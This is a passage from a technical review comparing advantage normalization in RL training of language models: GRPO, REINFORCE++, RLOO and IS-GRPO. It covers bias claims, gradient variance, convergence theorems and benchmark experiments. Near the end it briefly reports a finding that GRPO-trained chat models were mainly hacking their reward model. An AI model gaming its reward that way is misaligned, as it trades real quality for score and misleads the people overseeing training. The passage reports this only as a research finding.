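If these are scores from a preference model of the kind described earlier, the gap of 0.007 on the first prompt means that a person would prefer the best response to the worst 50.2% of the time. On the second prompt, the gap of 7 means they would do so 99.9% of the time. Per-prompt scaling gives the two sets of responses the same advantages. Adding 0.0001 to the divisor would shrink those on the first prompt by only 4%, while adding 0.01 would shrink them by about 80%. With two responses per prompt, scaling keeps only the sign of the score difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026)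 points out. How much harm it does to enlarge tiny score differences depends on whether they reflect quality or noise.

The arcsine analysis also doesn't cover rewards other than 0 and 1. With such rewards, per-prompt scaling can change which answer training favors, not just how much each prompt counts. For example, suppose a model is forecasting an event that has an 80% chance of happening, and its two responses put the chance at 70% and 90%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response gave to the actual outcome. The 90% forecast scores slightly higher than the other if the event happens and much lower if it doesn't. Under the mean-only rule, these differences nearly cancel, and the 90% forecast has an average advantage of −0.01. Under per-prompt scaling, its advantage is +1 whenever it scores higher and −1 whenever it scores lower, which averages to +0.6, so training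 pushes the model toward overconfidence.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that this distortion almost disappears without the division. *AlphaBet* (2026) compares training runs of GLM-4.5-Air that differ only in whether rewards were standardized within groups, under each of two scoring rules. Under both rules, standardization made the probability forecasts steadily worse by making them too extreme. The model's accuracy at picking the most likely outcome stayed about the same, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

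### What batch scaling still changes

Batch scaling changes the relative influence of training steps, but not of prompts within a step. In a step where every prompt has a 50% success rate, the divisor S′ is about 0.5. If every prompt later reaches 95%, S′ falls to about 0.22, and the same centred reward produces an advantage 2.3 times as large. In large groups, per-prompt scaling favors a 95% prompt over a 50% one by the same factor, but batch scaling applies that factor across training time instead of across prompts.

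The optimizer removes most of this effect. Language-model training commonly uses Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's typical size. Hou notes that multiplying all gradients by the same constant leaves Adam's updates unchanged. The cancellation is exact only if the factor stays constant. Adam's estimates average over many steps, so they adjust to a slow drift in S′ but not to a sudden jump. A KL penalty in the loss also limits the cancellation, because the advantage divisor does not rescale the penalty.

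The batch-wide divisor also depends on which prompts stay in the batch. In the earlier four-prompt batch, removing the solved prompt shrinks all the remaining advantages by 13%. Under per-prompt scaling, the same filter doesn't change the relative weights. Okonkwo and colleagues prove that discarding groups whose rewards are all equal only multiplies GRPO's objective by a constant.

### A convergence argument for batch scaling

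*SeeUPO* (Tianyi Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026; not the Jian Hu of REINFORCE++) gives a more formal argument for batch scaling. It uses mirror learning, a general theory of policy updates in which each update maximizes the expected advantage minus a "drift" term, a penalty for moving away from the old policy. If the drift is never negative and has zero gradient at the old policy, the theory guarantees that the expected reward never falls after an update.

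Their proof treats a complete response as a single action. With mean-only advantages, PPO's clipped update then meets both conditions. They then divide the advantages by a standard deviation δ that depends on the prompt, and attribute the difference between the new objective and the true advantage to the drift. They show that the drift is guaranteed to be nonnegative only if δ equals 1 on every prompt. For batch scaling, they argue that the batch's mean and standard deviation are fixed during an update, so the same policy maximizes the objective with or without them.

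The contrast between the two kinds of scaling is weaker than it looks. The first argument would also rule out a δ of 0.5 on every prompt, even though that only doubles the objective and doesn't move its maximum. The second argument would also allow per-prompt scaling if the model could adjust its behavior on each prompt independently, because multiplying one prompt's objective by a positive number does not change the best policy for that prompt. The two kinds of scaling have different best policies only when prompts share weights and improving performance on one can worsen it on another. The theorem shows that one way to obtain a guarantee fails for per-prompt scaling, not that training with it fails.

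The guarantee also depends on the strong assumptions that advantages are accurate and that each maximization problem is solved exactly. The extension to multi-turn tasks treats each turn as a separate agent with its own policy, although the real model uses the same weights for every turn. Subtracting the batch mean is harmless in this setting because the rewards are already centred within groups. Plain REINFORCE++ doesn't centre them this way, so the baseline can change the sign of an advantage, which affects clipping. *SeeUPO* lists REINFORCE++-baseline, as published, with GRPO among the methods without a guarantee because both clip token by token.

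The accompanying experiment only partly fits the theory. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with their own algorithm on two tool-use benchmarks, AppWorld and BFCL v4, changing only the normalization. Average success was 60.8% with batch scaling, 60.3% with per-prompt scaling and 47.1% with no scaling. The theory treats batch scaling and no scaling as equivalent, but they differed by almost 14 points. Most of that gap came from AppWorld, where the scores were 63.6% and 39.9%. Per-prompt scaling, for which the guarantee doesn't hold, nearly tied with batch scaling. One possible explanation is the KL penalty, which has a fixed coefficient and so has more relative effect when the advantages are smaller.

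## The claim that batch normalization is unbiased

Hu and colleagues make a different mathematical case for batch scaling, based on their theorem that GRPO's advantage is biased and their claim that their own is "effectively unbiased". The theorem's conclusion is correct for the rewards it covers, but batch-normalized advantages are biased in the same sense. A more useful test is whether the average update points in the direction that raises the mean reward. With a large batch, both versions of REINFORCE++ very nearly pass this test, while GRPO generally fails. RLOO and the mean-only recipe pass at any batch size.

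### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns G responses to one prompt. Their rewards are θ + ε, where θ is the prompt's true mean reward and ε is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The true advantage of a response is its reward minus the true mean, which is just its ε. GRPO estimates it as

A = (ε − ε̄)/D

where ε̄ is the average noise in the group and D is the group's standard deviation. The theorem states that for any group of two or more, the average of A for a given ε does not equal ε. In other words, if someone held one response fixed and resampled the rest of the group many times, its GRPO advantages would not average out to its true advantage.

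The proof starts with the numerator. The group mean includes the response itself, so subtracting it removes 1/G of the response's own noise and leaves (1 − 1/G) · ε on average. The divisor also depends on ε, because the average of D² is

((G − 1)²/G²) · σ² + ((G − 1)/G²) · ε²

With eight responses and σ = 1, this is 0.77 for a response with no noise and 1.75 for one three standard deviations from the mean. A reward far from the mean therefore increases its own divisor. Hu and colleagues combine the two results to get an average advantage of (1 − 1/G) · ε times the average of 1/D. This can't equal ε everywhere, because the average of 1/D isn't constant.

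The combining step contains an error. The numerator also includes the noise of the other responses, and Hu and colleagues argue that this noise averages to zero because it is equally likely to be positive or negative. But D is smaller when the other responses fall on the same side as ε, so the positive and negative cases do not cancel.

The error is easy to see with two responses, whose advantages are always +1 and −1. A response's average advantage for a given ε is its chance of beating the other response minus its chance of losing to it. With σ = 1, this average is 0.38 for ε = 0.5, 0.68 for ε = 1 and 0.95 for ε = 2. The formula in the proof gives infinity in all three cases, because near-ties make the average of 1/D infinite.

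The conclusion still holds, but for a simpler reason. No GRPO advantage can exceed √(G − 1), while normal noise has no upper limit, so the two cannot match when ε is large. This argument does not apply to rewards of 0 and 1, and with two responses per prompt, GRPO passes the test exactly for such rewards. A correct response gets +1 if the other is wrong and 0 if both are correct, which averages to 1 − p, its true advantage. A wrong response averages −p, also its true advantage.

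### Batch scaling fails the same test

Doubling every reward doubles the true advantages but leaves standardized advantages unchanged, so no method that divides by a standard deviation can match the true advantage on every reward scale. Even as the group size goes to infinity, A approaches ε/σ, which equals ε only if σ is 1. In the earlier four-prompt batch, REINFORCE++-baseline divides by 0.342, which makes every centred reward 2.9 times as large and would also be bias under the theorem's definition.

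A common multiplier does no harm, since the learning rate can absorb it. A fairer version of the test would therefore require only that the average advantage be proportional to the true one, with the same multiplier for every prompt. REINFORCE++-baseline nearly passes this version in a large batch. It keeps the factor of 1 − 1/G from the group mean whatever the batch size, so with four responses per prompt the factor is always 0.75. This is harmless as long as every group has the same size. But if the trainer dropped responses that crashed or timed out, a group of two would get a factor of 0.5 and a group of eight 0.875. RLOO avoids this problem, and its average advantage equals the true one exactly.

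Even the fairer version of the claim is false for plain REINFORCE++. The theorem assumes that all rewards share one true mean, but a batch mixes prompts with different means. As the batch grows, its mean converges to the average over all prompts, not to the mean for any particular prompt. Suppose the success rates in the four-prompt batch are the true ones. Before the division, a correct response on prompt A gets 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, three times its true advantage of 0.125. A wrong response on prompt C gets −0.625, five times its true advantage of −0.125. Each advantage is off by the prompt's success rate minus the batch average, and increasing the batch size does not remove this error.

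### Accurate advantages and accurate gradients

This offset does not bias the gradient, apart from a tiny error, because even an inaccurate baseline adds no bias if it is independent of the response it evaluates. The batch mean depends on that response only through its reward, which has a weight of 1/N in a batch of N responses. Before the advantages are divided by the batch standard deviation, the expected gradient is exactly 1 − 1/N times the true one, or 99.9% of it with 1,024 responses. The division adds another error of order 1/N, because each reward slightly affects the standard deviation. With 1,024 responses and the same mix of rewards as in the four-prompt batch, this effect changes a response's advantage by about 0.03%.

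*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) defines bias separately for gradient estimates and for advantages. A gradient estimate is unbiased if its average is the true gradient, and an advantage is unbiased if its average is zero. By the second definition, GRPO's advantages are unbiased, since they sum to zero in every group. Conversely, one earlier method that trains a model to raise the best reward among K responses has an unbiased gradient estimate but biased advantages, since they are never negative.

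"Unbiased" can also refer to what happens after a trainer discards groups whose rewards are all equal. The table compares the recipes under all three meanings. "True advantage" means the reward minus the prompt's true mean reward. The table covers the first update on a fresh batch with equal group sizes, and ignores the KL penalty and division by length.

| Recipe | Average advantage of a given response | Average gradient | Average gradient after discarding all-equal groups |
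|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | the true advantage | that of mean reward | same direction |
| Mean-only | 1 − 1/G times the true advantage | same direction as mean reward | same direction |
| GRPO | generally not proportional to the true advantage | that of a different objective | that of the same different objective |
| REINFORCE++ | the true advantage plus an offset for the prompt, rescaled | same direction as mean reward, up to order 1/N | wrong weights on prompts |
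| REINFORCE++-baseline | nearly proportional to the true advantage | same direction as mean reward, up to order 1/N | same direction, up to order 1/N |

GRPO's different objective is the arcsine objective from the previous section. For 0/1 rewards and groups of two or three responses, it reduces to mean reward.

The last column matters for plain REINFORCE++ when it samples several responses per prompt. Under this recipe, all-equal groups have nonzero advantages, which help the offsets cancel. With eight responses per prompt and a batch mean of 0.5, discarding these groups reduces the weight of prompts with 5% or 95% success rates to about two-thirds of what it should be relative to a 50% prompt. The other recipes give all-equal groups zero advantages, so discarding them doesn't change the sum.

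Clipping also disturbs the cancellation when REINFORCE++ makes several updates on one batch. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that once an algorithm limits the ratio of new to old probabilities, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes the expected update. Subtracting the group mean removes any such constant, but subtracting the batch mean leaves the prompt's offset in place. Even with the group mean, limiting individual tokens' ratios generally leaves another bias. The effect may be small in practice, since clipping rarely occurred in Ahmadian and colleagues' runs.

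### The cost in noise

An inaccurate baseline mainly makes the gradient noisier. In the four-prompt batch, the rewards have a variance of 0.234. Half of this, 0.117, comes from differences among responses to the same prompt, and the other half comes from differences in success rates between prompts. Subtracting a group baseline removes the variance between prompts, but subtracting the batch mean does not.

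In Han and Hu's formula, a baseline that differs from a prompt's mean reward by m raises the variance of the gradient estimate by m² times the average squared length of ∇log π, divided by the number of responses. A further term appears if the reward is correlated with that squared length. Without this correlation, the variance is roughly proportional to the average squared advantage before any rescaling. In this example, using the batch mean as the baseline therefore doubles the variance compared with using each prompt's true success rate.

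A real group mean doesn't know the true success rate and has to estimate it from a few responses. *Shrinking the Variance* proposes a compromise, called a shrinkage baseline, that averages the group mean and the batch mean after leaving out the response's own reward. The best weight on the batch mean rises when the group means are noisy and falls when prompts differ a lot in difficulty. With the even split of variance in this example and many prompts, the best weight is 1/G. The average squared advantages would then be:

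| Responses per prompt | Batch mean | Leave-one-out group mean | Best mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.234 | 0.156 | 0.146 |
| 8 | 0.234 | 0.134 | 0.132 |
| 16 | 0.234 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The group mean is no better than the batch mean with two responses per prompt, but with eight it removes most of the avoidable noise, and mixing in the batch mean adds little. In the paper's math experiments, which used four responses to each of 64 questions, the mixed baseline outperformed the leave-one-out group mean.

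The comparison depends on how much prompts vary in difficulty. If every prompt had a 50% success rate, the batch mean would be an excellent baseline. If half the prompts had a success rate of 95% and half 5%, the variance within prompts would be 0.0475 and the total variance 0.25, so the batch mean would produce about five times as much noise as a perfect baseline.

These figures leave out a benefit of plain REINFORCE++. Sampling one response per prompt allows more prompts for the same number of responses, which reduces the gradient noise from the choice of prompts. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates this noise from the noise in the responses. With 1,024 responses in total, taking eight per prompt instead of one cuts the number of prompts from 1,024 to 128 and makes the variance from prompt choice eight times as large. The best group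 size balances this increase against the benefit of a more accurate baseline. Whether one response per prompt is less noisy overall depends on how much the gradients differ between prompts, which can't be determined from the rewards alone.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the group grows, the error of the group-mean recipe without division approaches that of a method that uses each prompt's true mean reward. They also prove, assuming that the squared norm of ∇log π is uncorrelated with reward, that no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better in this limit. Han and Hu doubt this assumption because longer responses tend to have larger gradients and response length is often correlated with reward. They conclude that the mean reward may be far from the best baseline. Their objection applies to the batch mean as well, so it is not a reason to prefer REINFORCE++.

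### Groups with both correct and wrong responses

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, reach a conclusion that sounds like Hu and colleagues' theorem but concerns something else. They study mean-only advantages with 0/1 rewards and count only groups with at least one correct and one wrong response. In these mixed groups, the group mean is too high on average when the success rate is below 50% and too low when it is above 50%. They state that the group mean is unbiased over all groups.

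On a prompt with a 5% success rate, the model fails all eight times in 66% of groups of eight responses, and these groups drop out. In the mixed groups that remain, the share of correct responses is at least one in eight, or 12.5%, and averages 14.9%, almost three times the true rate. A correct response therefore gets an average advantage of 0.83 instead of its true 0.95, and a wrong one gets −0.145 instead of −0.05. On a prompt with a 95% success rate, the errors reverse, and wrong responses get too small a penalty while correct ones get too large a reward. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much.

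That conclusion does not follow for the mean-only recipe. The correct response's drop from 0.95 to 0.83 is the usual factor of 7/8, which applies with or without the filter. A correct response to such a hard prompt almost guarantees a mixed group, so counting only mixed groups barely changes its value. The filter does magnify the penalty for wrong responses, but this offsets the loss of the discarded groups. The prompt produces a mixed group about a third of the time, and the average update from a mixed group is about three times the average over all groups, so the prompt's overall average update is the same as without the filter. If the trainer replaces discarded groups with new prompts, the update changes only by a factor common to all prompts.

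Changing the divisor does not remove the error within mixed groups. Yang and colleagues prove this for per-prompt scaling, where the mean and standard deviation come from the same selected responses. On the 5% prompt, dividing the true advantage of a correct response by the true standard deviation would give 4.36, but a group of eight can give at most 2.65. Batch scaling does not remove the error either, because it multiplies the errors on every prompt by the same number.

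Yang and colleagues also tested real prompts, 50 from the MATH dataset and 50 from DAPO-Math-17k, on which Qwen3-4B-Base had answered correctly once in eight attempts. They then sampled 128 responses to each prompt. Only 24 of the MATH prompts and 15 of the DAPO prompts had success rates below one in eight. For the rest, the original group mean was about right or too low. This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes the true success rate and averages over possible groups. During training, only the group's results are known, and whether one in eight is too high or too low depends on the mix of prompts in the dataset.

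Their correction compares each group's mean with a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy. It enlarges the advantages of correct responses and shrinks those of wrong ones on harder prompts, and it does the opposite on easier prompts. Adding it to GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on five math benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%. Doubling the group size to 16 without the correction raised the average only to 47.0%, although the larger group cuts the error in the group mean by about 60% on a prompt with a 5% success rate. The correction probably helps mainly by giving more weight to rare outcomes, not by removing a bias.

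## The case for scaling each prompt separately

Per-prompt scaling multiplies a prompt's gradient by 1/σ, where σ = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of its 0/1 rewards and p is the probability of a reward of 1. Liu and colleagues call the result a bias. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) interpret the same factor as a step size adapted to each prompt. They argue that prompts with nearly uniform rewards have flatter objectives, so an optimizer can safely take longer steps on them.

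### Curvature and step size

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If the curvature never exceeds L, a step of 1/L times the gradient cannot lower the objective, and 1/L is a standard step size.

A model with a single weight u and success rate p = 1/(1 + e^−u) shows why curvature might depend on reward variance. The slope of p with respect to u is p(1 − p), which is also the reward variance. The second derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so its magnitude never exceeds that variance. At a 95% success rate the variance is low, so the slope is small and changes slowly.

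Ge and colleagues prove a general version for log-linear policies, in which each response has a fixed list of features and its probability is proportional to the exponential of their weighted sum. If X is the largest norm of any prompt's feature matrix, the curvature of that prompt's success rate p is at most 4X² · p(1 − p). The curvature can be far below this bound. In the one-weight model, it is zero at a success rate of 50%, where the variance is highest, and peaks at about 21% and 79%.

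This lemma alone would suggest dividing by the variance. The standard deviation comes from a second lemma, which shows that the curvature stays below (5/2)X²σ within a distance of σ/X from the current weights. A GRPO step with a learning rate of 2/(5X²) moves the weights by at most 0.8σ/X, so the bound holds along the whole step.

But the paper's appendix also shows that the variance changes by at most a factor of e^(2Xd) when the weights move a distance d. Together with the first lemma, this would also justify dividing by the variance with a smaller learning rate, which would guarantee more progress on near-deterministic prompts than GRPO's rule does. The curvature argument therefore supports longer steps on these prompts, but it supports the log-odds rule that Davis and Recht discuss at least as well as it supports GRPO's.

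### Two bounds on convergence

The convergence theorems describe a simplified algorithm that picks one of n prompts at random for each step and follows its exact gradient. Let p₀ be a prompt's initial success rate. With mean-only advantages and a learning rate of 1/X², the smallest expected squared gradient for that prompt over T steps is at most

2n(1 − p₀)X²/T

With per-prompt scaling and a learning rate of 2/(5X²), the bound is

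2n(1 − p₀)X²/T · C

where C is 5/2 times the average of σ over the steps (strictly, of an upper bound on σ). Averaged over prompts, GRPO has the better bound if C is below 1. This requires an average standard deviation below 0.4, the value for a prompt with a success rate of 20% or 80%. Since σ is never above 0.5, C is never above 1.25.

The theorems also guarantee a minimum gain from each step. For a gradient of a given size, GRPO's minimum is 20% smaller than the mean-only minimum at a 50% success rate, but 1.8 times as large at 95% and four times as large at 99%.

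A smaller upper bound does not prove that training is faster. The bounds also apply to the size of the gradient, not the success rate. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, call bounding the gradient a weaker notion of convergence than bounding the reward. A prompt that the model almost never solves has a gradient close to zero, so it counts as nearly converged. If every prompt were stuck at a 1% success rate, C would be 0.25.

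There is no theorem for batch scaling, and the condition on C doesn't require prompts to differ in success rate. If every prompt had a success rate of 95%, C would be 0.54, but per-prompt and batch scaling would divide by almost the same number in large groups. Both would take longer steps than mean-only training with a fixed learning rate. The theorems therefore support dividing by some standard deviation as training progresses, but they favor each prompt's own only to the extent that success rates differ within a batch.

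### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption of 0/1 rewards fits math problems but not learned reward models. The theorems also assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is false for math, where many chains of reasoning lead to the same answer. This second problem matters little, because the curvature bound still holds if p is the total probability of all correct responses.

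The log-linear policy is a more serious simplification, because a language model's internal features change during training while the theorems hold them fixed. The feature matrix X also has a row for every possible response, so it could be enormous and the learning rates in the theorems tiny. The theorems use exact gradients, which have no sampling noise, while real GRPO estimates both the gradient and the standard deviation from the same few responses. Ge and colleagues do not expect their constants to apply exactly in practical training.

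The theorems also assume that prompts have orthogonal features, so an update on one prompt doesn't affect any other. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B using cosine similarity, which is 0 for orthogonal directions and 1 for identical ones. Across 1,000 pairs of questions, the absolute similarity of the model's internal representations averaged 0.088, and more than 90% of pairs were below 0.15. The gradients of 4,950 pairs of prompts were also nearly orthogonal at the start of training, but they became more closely coupled during training and were no longer nearly orthogonal by the end.

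If the assumption held exactly, training on one problem would not affect performance on another. The first two theorems therefore do not cover the case where difficulty bias could do damage.

Ge and colleagues tested the link between curvature and reward variance using the diagonal Fisher information, estimated from squared gradients of the log-probabilities of sampled responses. Its correlation with reward variance was 0.41 when they measured both at the same checkpoint and close to zero when they used different checkpoints. This moderately supports the link. Fisher information is related to the curvature in the lemma, but it is computed without the rewards, so the correlation could partly reflect how varied the responses to a prompt are.

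Suk and Duan reach a less favorable conclusion about per-prompt scaling, using a model of training that allows many correct responses and analyzes generation token by token. Their condition for safe convergence requires the step to shrink in proportion to 1 − p as the success rate p approaches 1. Mean-only updates shrink at that rate, but updates with per-prompt scaling in very large groups shrink only as √(1 − p). Relative to the safe limit, a GRPO step is about ten times as large at a 99% success rate as at 50%. Suk and Duan suggest that this overshooting may explain why some training runs level off below 100%.

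Their condition is sufficient for convergence, but they do not show that violating it causes failure near p = 1. Their example of collapse from oversized steps starts with a falling success rate and doesn't depend on the 1 − p factor. Small groups also limit the problem. The extra weight from per-prompt scaling levels off, and GRPO's average update eventually also shrinks in proportion to 1 − p.

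### Experiments with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Ge and colleagues kept the group mean as the baseline and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the minibatch's, and not dividing at all. Their batch-scaled version is close to REINFORCE++-baseline, which also applies one divisor to every prompt, but it uses the standard deviation of the raw rewards instead of the centred rewards. The raw standard deviation stays large when the model solves some prompts but never others.

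In the smaller experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems, for 500 steps with 64 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. They used another model to split the data into 4,695 easy and 1,909 hard problems. For training, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of final accuracy over three random seeds.

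| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2% ± 0.4 | 87.1% ± 1.2 | 58.3% ± 0.9 |
| Minibatch standard deviation | 96.1% ± 0.5 | 85.3% ± 1.3 | 55.7% ± 1.1 |
| None | 95.1% ± 0.6 | 84.2% ± 1.5 | 54.1% ± 1.3 |

Per-prompt scaling beat batch scaling by 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6 percentage points. The first and third differences are about three standard errors, but the second is less than two, which is weak evidence with only three seeds. Batch scaling also beat no scaling in every column, by 1.0 to 1.6 points. If those gains are real, between 38% and 48% of GRPO's lead over mean-only training comes from dividing every prompt's advantages by the same number, which doesn't favor any prompt within a batch.

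The choice of learning rate probably does not explain GRPO's lead. The researchers tried five rates for each method, with three seeds each, and reported all methods at the rate that worked best for mean-only training. They write that results were qualitatively similar when each method used its own best rate.

The curves overlapped for the first 100 steps and separated over the next 200. At step 300, accuracy on the hard problems was about 85% with per-prompt scaling, 80% with batch scaling and 78% with no scaling. The gaps then narrowed. Ge and colleagues explain that the curves overlapped early because many groups had identical rewards and the remaining prompts had similar success rates, so the two divisors had nearly the same effect. In the middle phase, success rates spread out while gradients from different prompts still interfered little.

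That explanation fits the timing, but the experiment did not vary the spread of success rates independently. The condition on C does not explain the timing, because C was below 1 from the start, even while all the methods tied. C ended at 0.28 on the easy problems and 0.45 on the hard ones.

For models with seven billion parameters, the results depended on the training set. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on levels 3 to 5 of MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on problems from AMC, a high-school competition. After 400 steps, per-prompt scaling scored about 2 points higher than batch scaling and about 6 points higher than mean-only training, but with only one seed per method. A further test on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 showed a slight trend in favor of normalization.

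The other experiment used 256 problems from all five levels, of which the model could already solve 68%. Over the last three evaluations, accuracy averaged 85.9% with per-prompt scaling, 85.4% with batch scaling and 86.1% with no scaling. Each figure had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three seeds, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The model was evaluated on the same problems it trained on, and with 16 prompts per step for 500 steps, each problem came up about 31 times on average. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the overfitting that worries Hu and colleagues, which would appear on new problems.

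Ge and colleagues attribute the tie to the high starting accuracy, which left only a few, similar prompts with a useful gradient. They note that in groups of eight, per-prompt scaling can change the relative weight of two active prompts by at most a factor of 1.5. This limit also applied to the smaller model, so it can't explain why only the larger one showed a tie. The 1.5-billion-parameter runs also differed in dataset and batch size, so it's hard to say whether model size mattered.

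These findings are weaker than the claims in the 2025 workshop version of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. Its abstract reported that normalization "consistently improves stability and convergence" on synthetic tasks and GSM8K. In another workshop abstract, Ge, Yin and colleagues described the orthogonality assumption as "mild". The 2026 version reports that the assumption holds less well as training proceeds, and it limits the expected benefit to batches whose prompts have different reward variances.

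### Sampling prompts by their standard deviation

The 2026 version also introduces IS-GRPO (importance-sampling GRPO), which does not need the orthogonality assumption. It draws each prompt with probability proportional to σ and then divides the prompt's gradient by σ, as GRPO does, so the two factors cancel on average. Suppose one prompt has a success rate of 50% and another 95%. Per-prompt scaling multiplies their gradients by 2 and 4.6, but IS-GRPO draws the first prompt 70% of the time and the second 30%. Multiplying each weight by its sampling frequency gives 1.4 for both prompts, so the average update points in the direction that raises mean reward.

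The convergence bound has one term for progress from the starting point and one for noise. The first term for IS-GRPO is the mean-only term multiplied by 4C/5, which equals twice the average standard deviation and so can't exceed 1. In the 7B run, C ended at 0.47, which makes this factor about 0.38. The noise coefficients of the two methods remained comparable.

Most of the improvement in the bound therefore comes from the first term, which improves because IS-GRPO's average update is longer. Its length is that of the mean-reward gradient divided by twice the average standard deviation. A rising learning rate could lengthen mean-only updates by the same amount, but with uniform sampling it would produce more noise. If half the prompts were already solved, for example, half of a uniformly sampled batch would have no gradient.

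In *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) derive how often to sample each starting point, which can be a prompt or a partial response, to minimize gradient noise. If the gradients of log-probabilities are similar in size, the optimal rate is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of rewards from that point, times how often the model reaches it. Dividing the advantages by σ then leaves the average gradient unchanged. Wang, Liu and Wang note that standard GRPO does the division without this sampling. *MMR1* (2025) proves that prompts with higher reward variance guarantee larger expected improvements under both plain REINFORCE and GRPO, so a gain from sampling such prompts need not come from the divisor.

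In the experiment on 256 MATH problems, IS-GRPO averaged 87.1% over the last three evaluations, 1.0 point above mean-only training and 1.2 above ordinary GRPO. Both leads are about two standard errors. At step 50, IS-GRPO was 3.5 points ahead of mean-only training, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. Ge and colleagues say it led early because it stops drawing prompts it has identified as solved.

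The sampling rule they describe would not work that quickly. It starts each prompt's estimated standard deviation at 0.5 and, after each draw, adds 90% of the old estimate to 10% of the new measurement. By step 50, the algorithm had drawn each prompt about three times on average. Three all-correct groups would lower a prompt's estimate only to 0.36, so the algorithm would still draw it about three-quarters as often as a prompt with a 50% success rate. Avoiding solved prompts could help later in the run, but it can explain only part of an early lead.

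IS-GRPO does not separate the benefit of adaptive steps from the effect of changing the objective. Its lead over mean-only training can't come from a different objective, because both optimize mean reward. Nor can it come from giving near-deterministic prompts more total influence, because the sampling cancels their longer steps. IS-GRPO differs from ordinary GRPO in both its objective and the share of responses it spends on useful prompts.

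For a single prompt, taking a longer step and giving the prompt more weight in the objective are the same multiplication, so only a whole training run can distinguish them. If per-prompt scaling only speeds up training, mean-only training should eventually catch up, but if the changed objective matters, a difference should remain after both converge. In the GSM8K experiment, GRPO's lead over mean-only training on the hard problems fell from about 7 points at step 300 to about 3 at step 500, which suggests that at least part of the lead came from faster training.

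## The REINFORCE++ authors' own experiments

Hu and colleagues compared REINFORCE++ with GRPO in complete training runs on chat, math, logic puzzles and tool use. REINFORCE++ usually did better on problems unlike those in training, while GRPO did about as well or slightly better on problems similar to them. But every comparison changed something besides the divisor used to normalize advantages, and they report no repeated runs with different random seeds and no error bars.

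| Experiment | Starting model | Training prompts | Variant compared with GRPO | What changed besides the divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Llama-3-8B, already fine-tuned | 20,000 varied prompts | REINFORCE++ | mean, responses per prompt, place of the KL penalty |
| Memorization | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 problems from AIME 2024 | REINFORCE++ | mean, place of the KL penalty |
| Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Knights and Knaves puzzles | REINFORCE++ | mean, place of the KL penalty |
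| Math | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 8,000 MATH problems | REINFORCE++ | mean, place of the KL penalty |
| Tool use | Qwen2.5-7B | two sets of math problems | REINFORCE++-baseline | formula for the KL penalty |

### Chat

For the chat experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 700,000 human comparisons. They tested the resulting chat models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests where another language model compares each answer with a reference model's answer. GRPO scored 46.8 and REINFORCE++ scored 46.7. This difference is well within chance variation, which can shift a score on 500 requests by about two points.

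Hu and colleagues consider REINFORCE++ slightly better because its answers were shorter, averaging 832 tokens against GRPO's 860. That works out to 0.0561 points per token for REINFORCE++ and 0.0544 for GRPO. This ratio is a poor measure of quality, since a model that scored only 40 with 600-token answers would beat both on it. Judge models tend to favor longer answers, but a 3% difference in length probably has little effect on their scores.

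The mid-2025 version of the paper also has a row for REINFORCE++-baseline, which is missing from the November table. There, Hu and colleagues also tested the chat models on tasks outside the chat training, using math problems from GSM8K and MATH and programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP.

| Method | Mean | Divisor | Arena-Hard | Tokens per answer | Average on math and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
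| Before training | | | | | 82.4 |
| REINFORCE++ | batch | batch | 46.7 | 832 | 85.4 |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | group | batch | 44.2 | 834 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | group | group | 46.8 | 860 | 83.5 |
| RLOO | rest of the group | none | 44.6 | 866 | 82.7 |
| ReMax | one extra response | none | 45.1 | 805 | 83.3 |

ReMax is another critic-free method. Its baseline is the reward of the response the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Hu and colleagues list ReMax's average score as 84.05, but its four scores average 83.30.

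REINFORCE++-baseline is the most informative row, because it shares GRPO's group mean and differs from it only in the divisor and the KL term. It scored 2.6 points below GRPO on Arena-Hard and 0.3 below on the other tasks. These gaps could be noise, but they don't suggest that replacing the group's standard deviation with the batch's helped. RLOO scored close to REINFORCE++-baseline on both measures.

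Plain REINFORCE++ did best on the other tasks. It uses the same divisor as the baseline variant, so its lead over that variant must come from the batch mean, the number of responses per prompt, the KL penalty or chance. Its lead over GRPO depends heavily on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. REINFORCE++ solved 141 and GRPO solved 132, and that nine-problem gap accounts for 69% of the difference between their averages.

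### Slower growth or smaller steps

In the chat runs, GRPO's reward stayed above REINFORCE++'s, but its KL divergence from the starting model also rose much faster. Hu and colleagues conclude that GRPO was mainly hacking the reward model. They describe REINFORCE++ as slower but steadier, with more real improvement per unit of KL.

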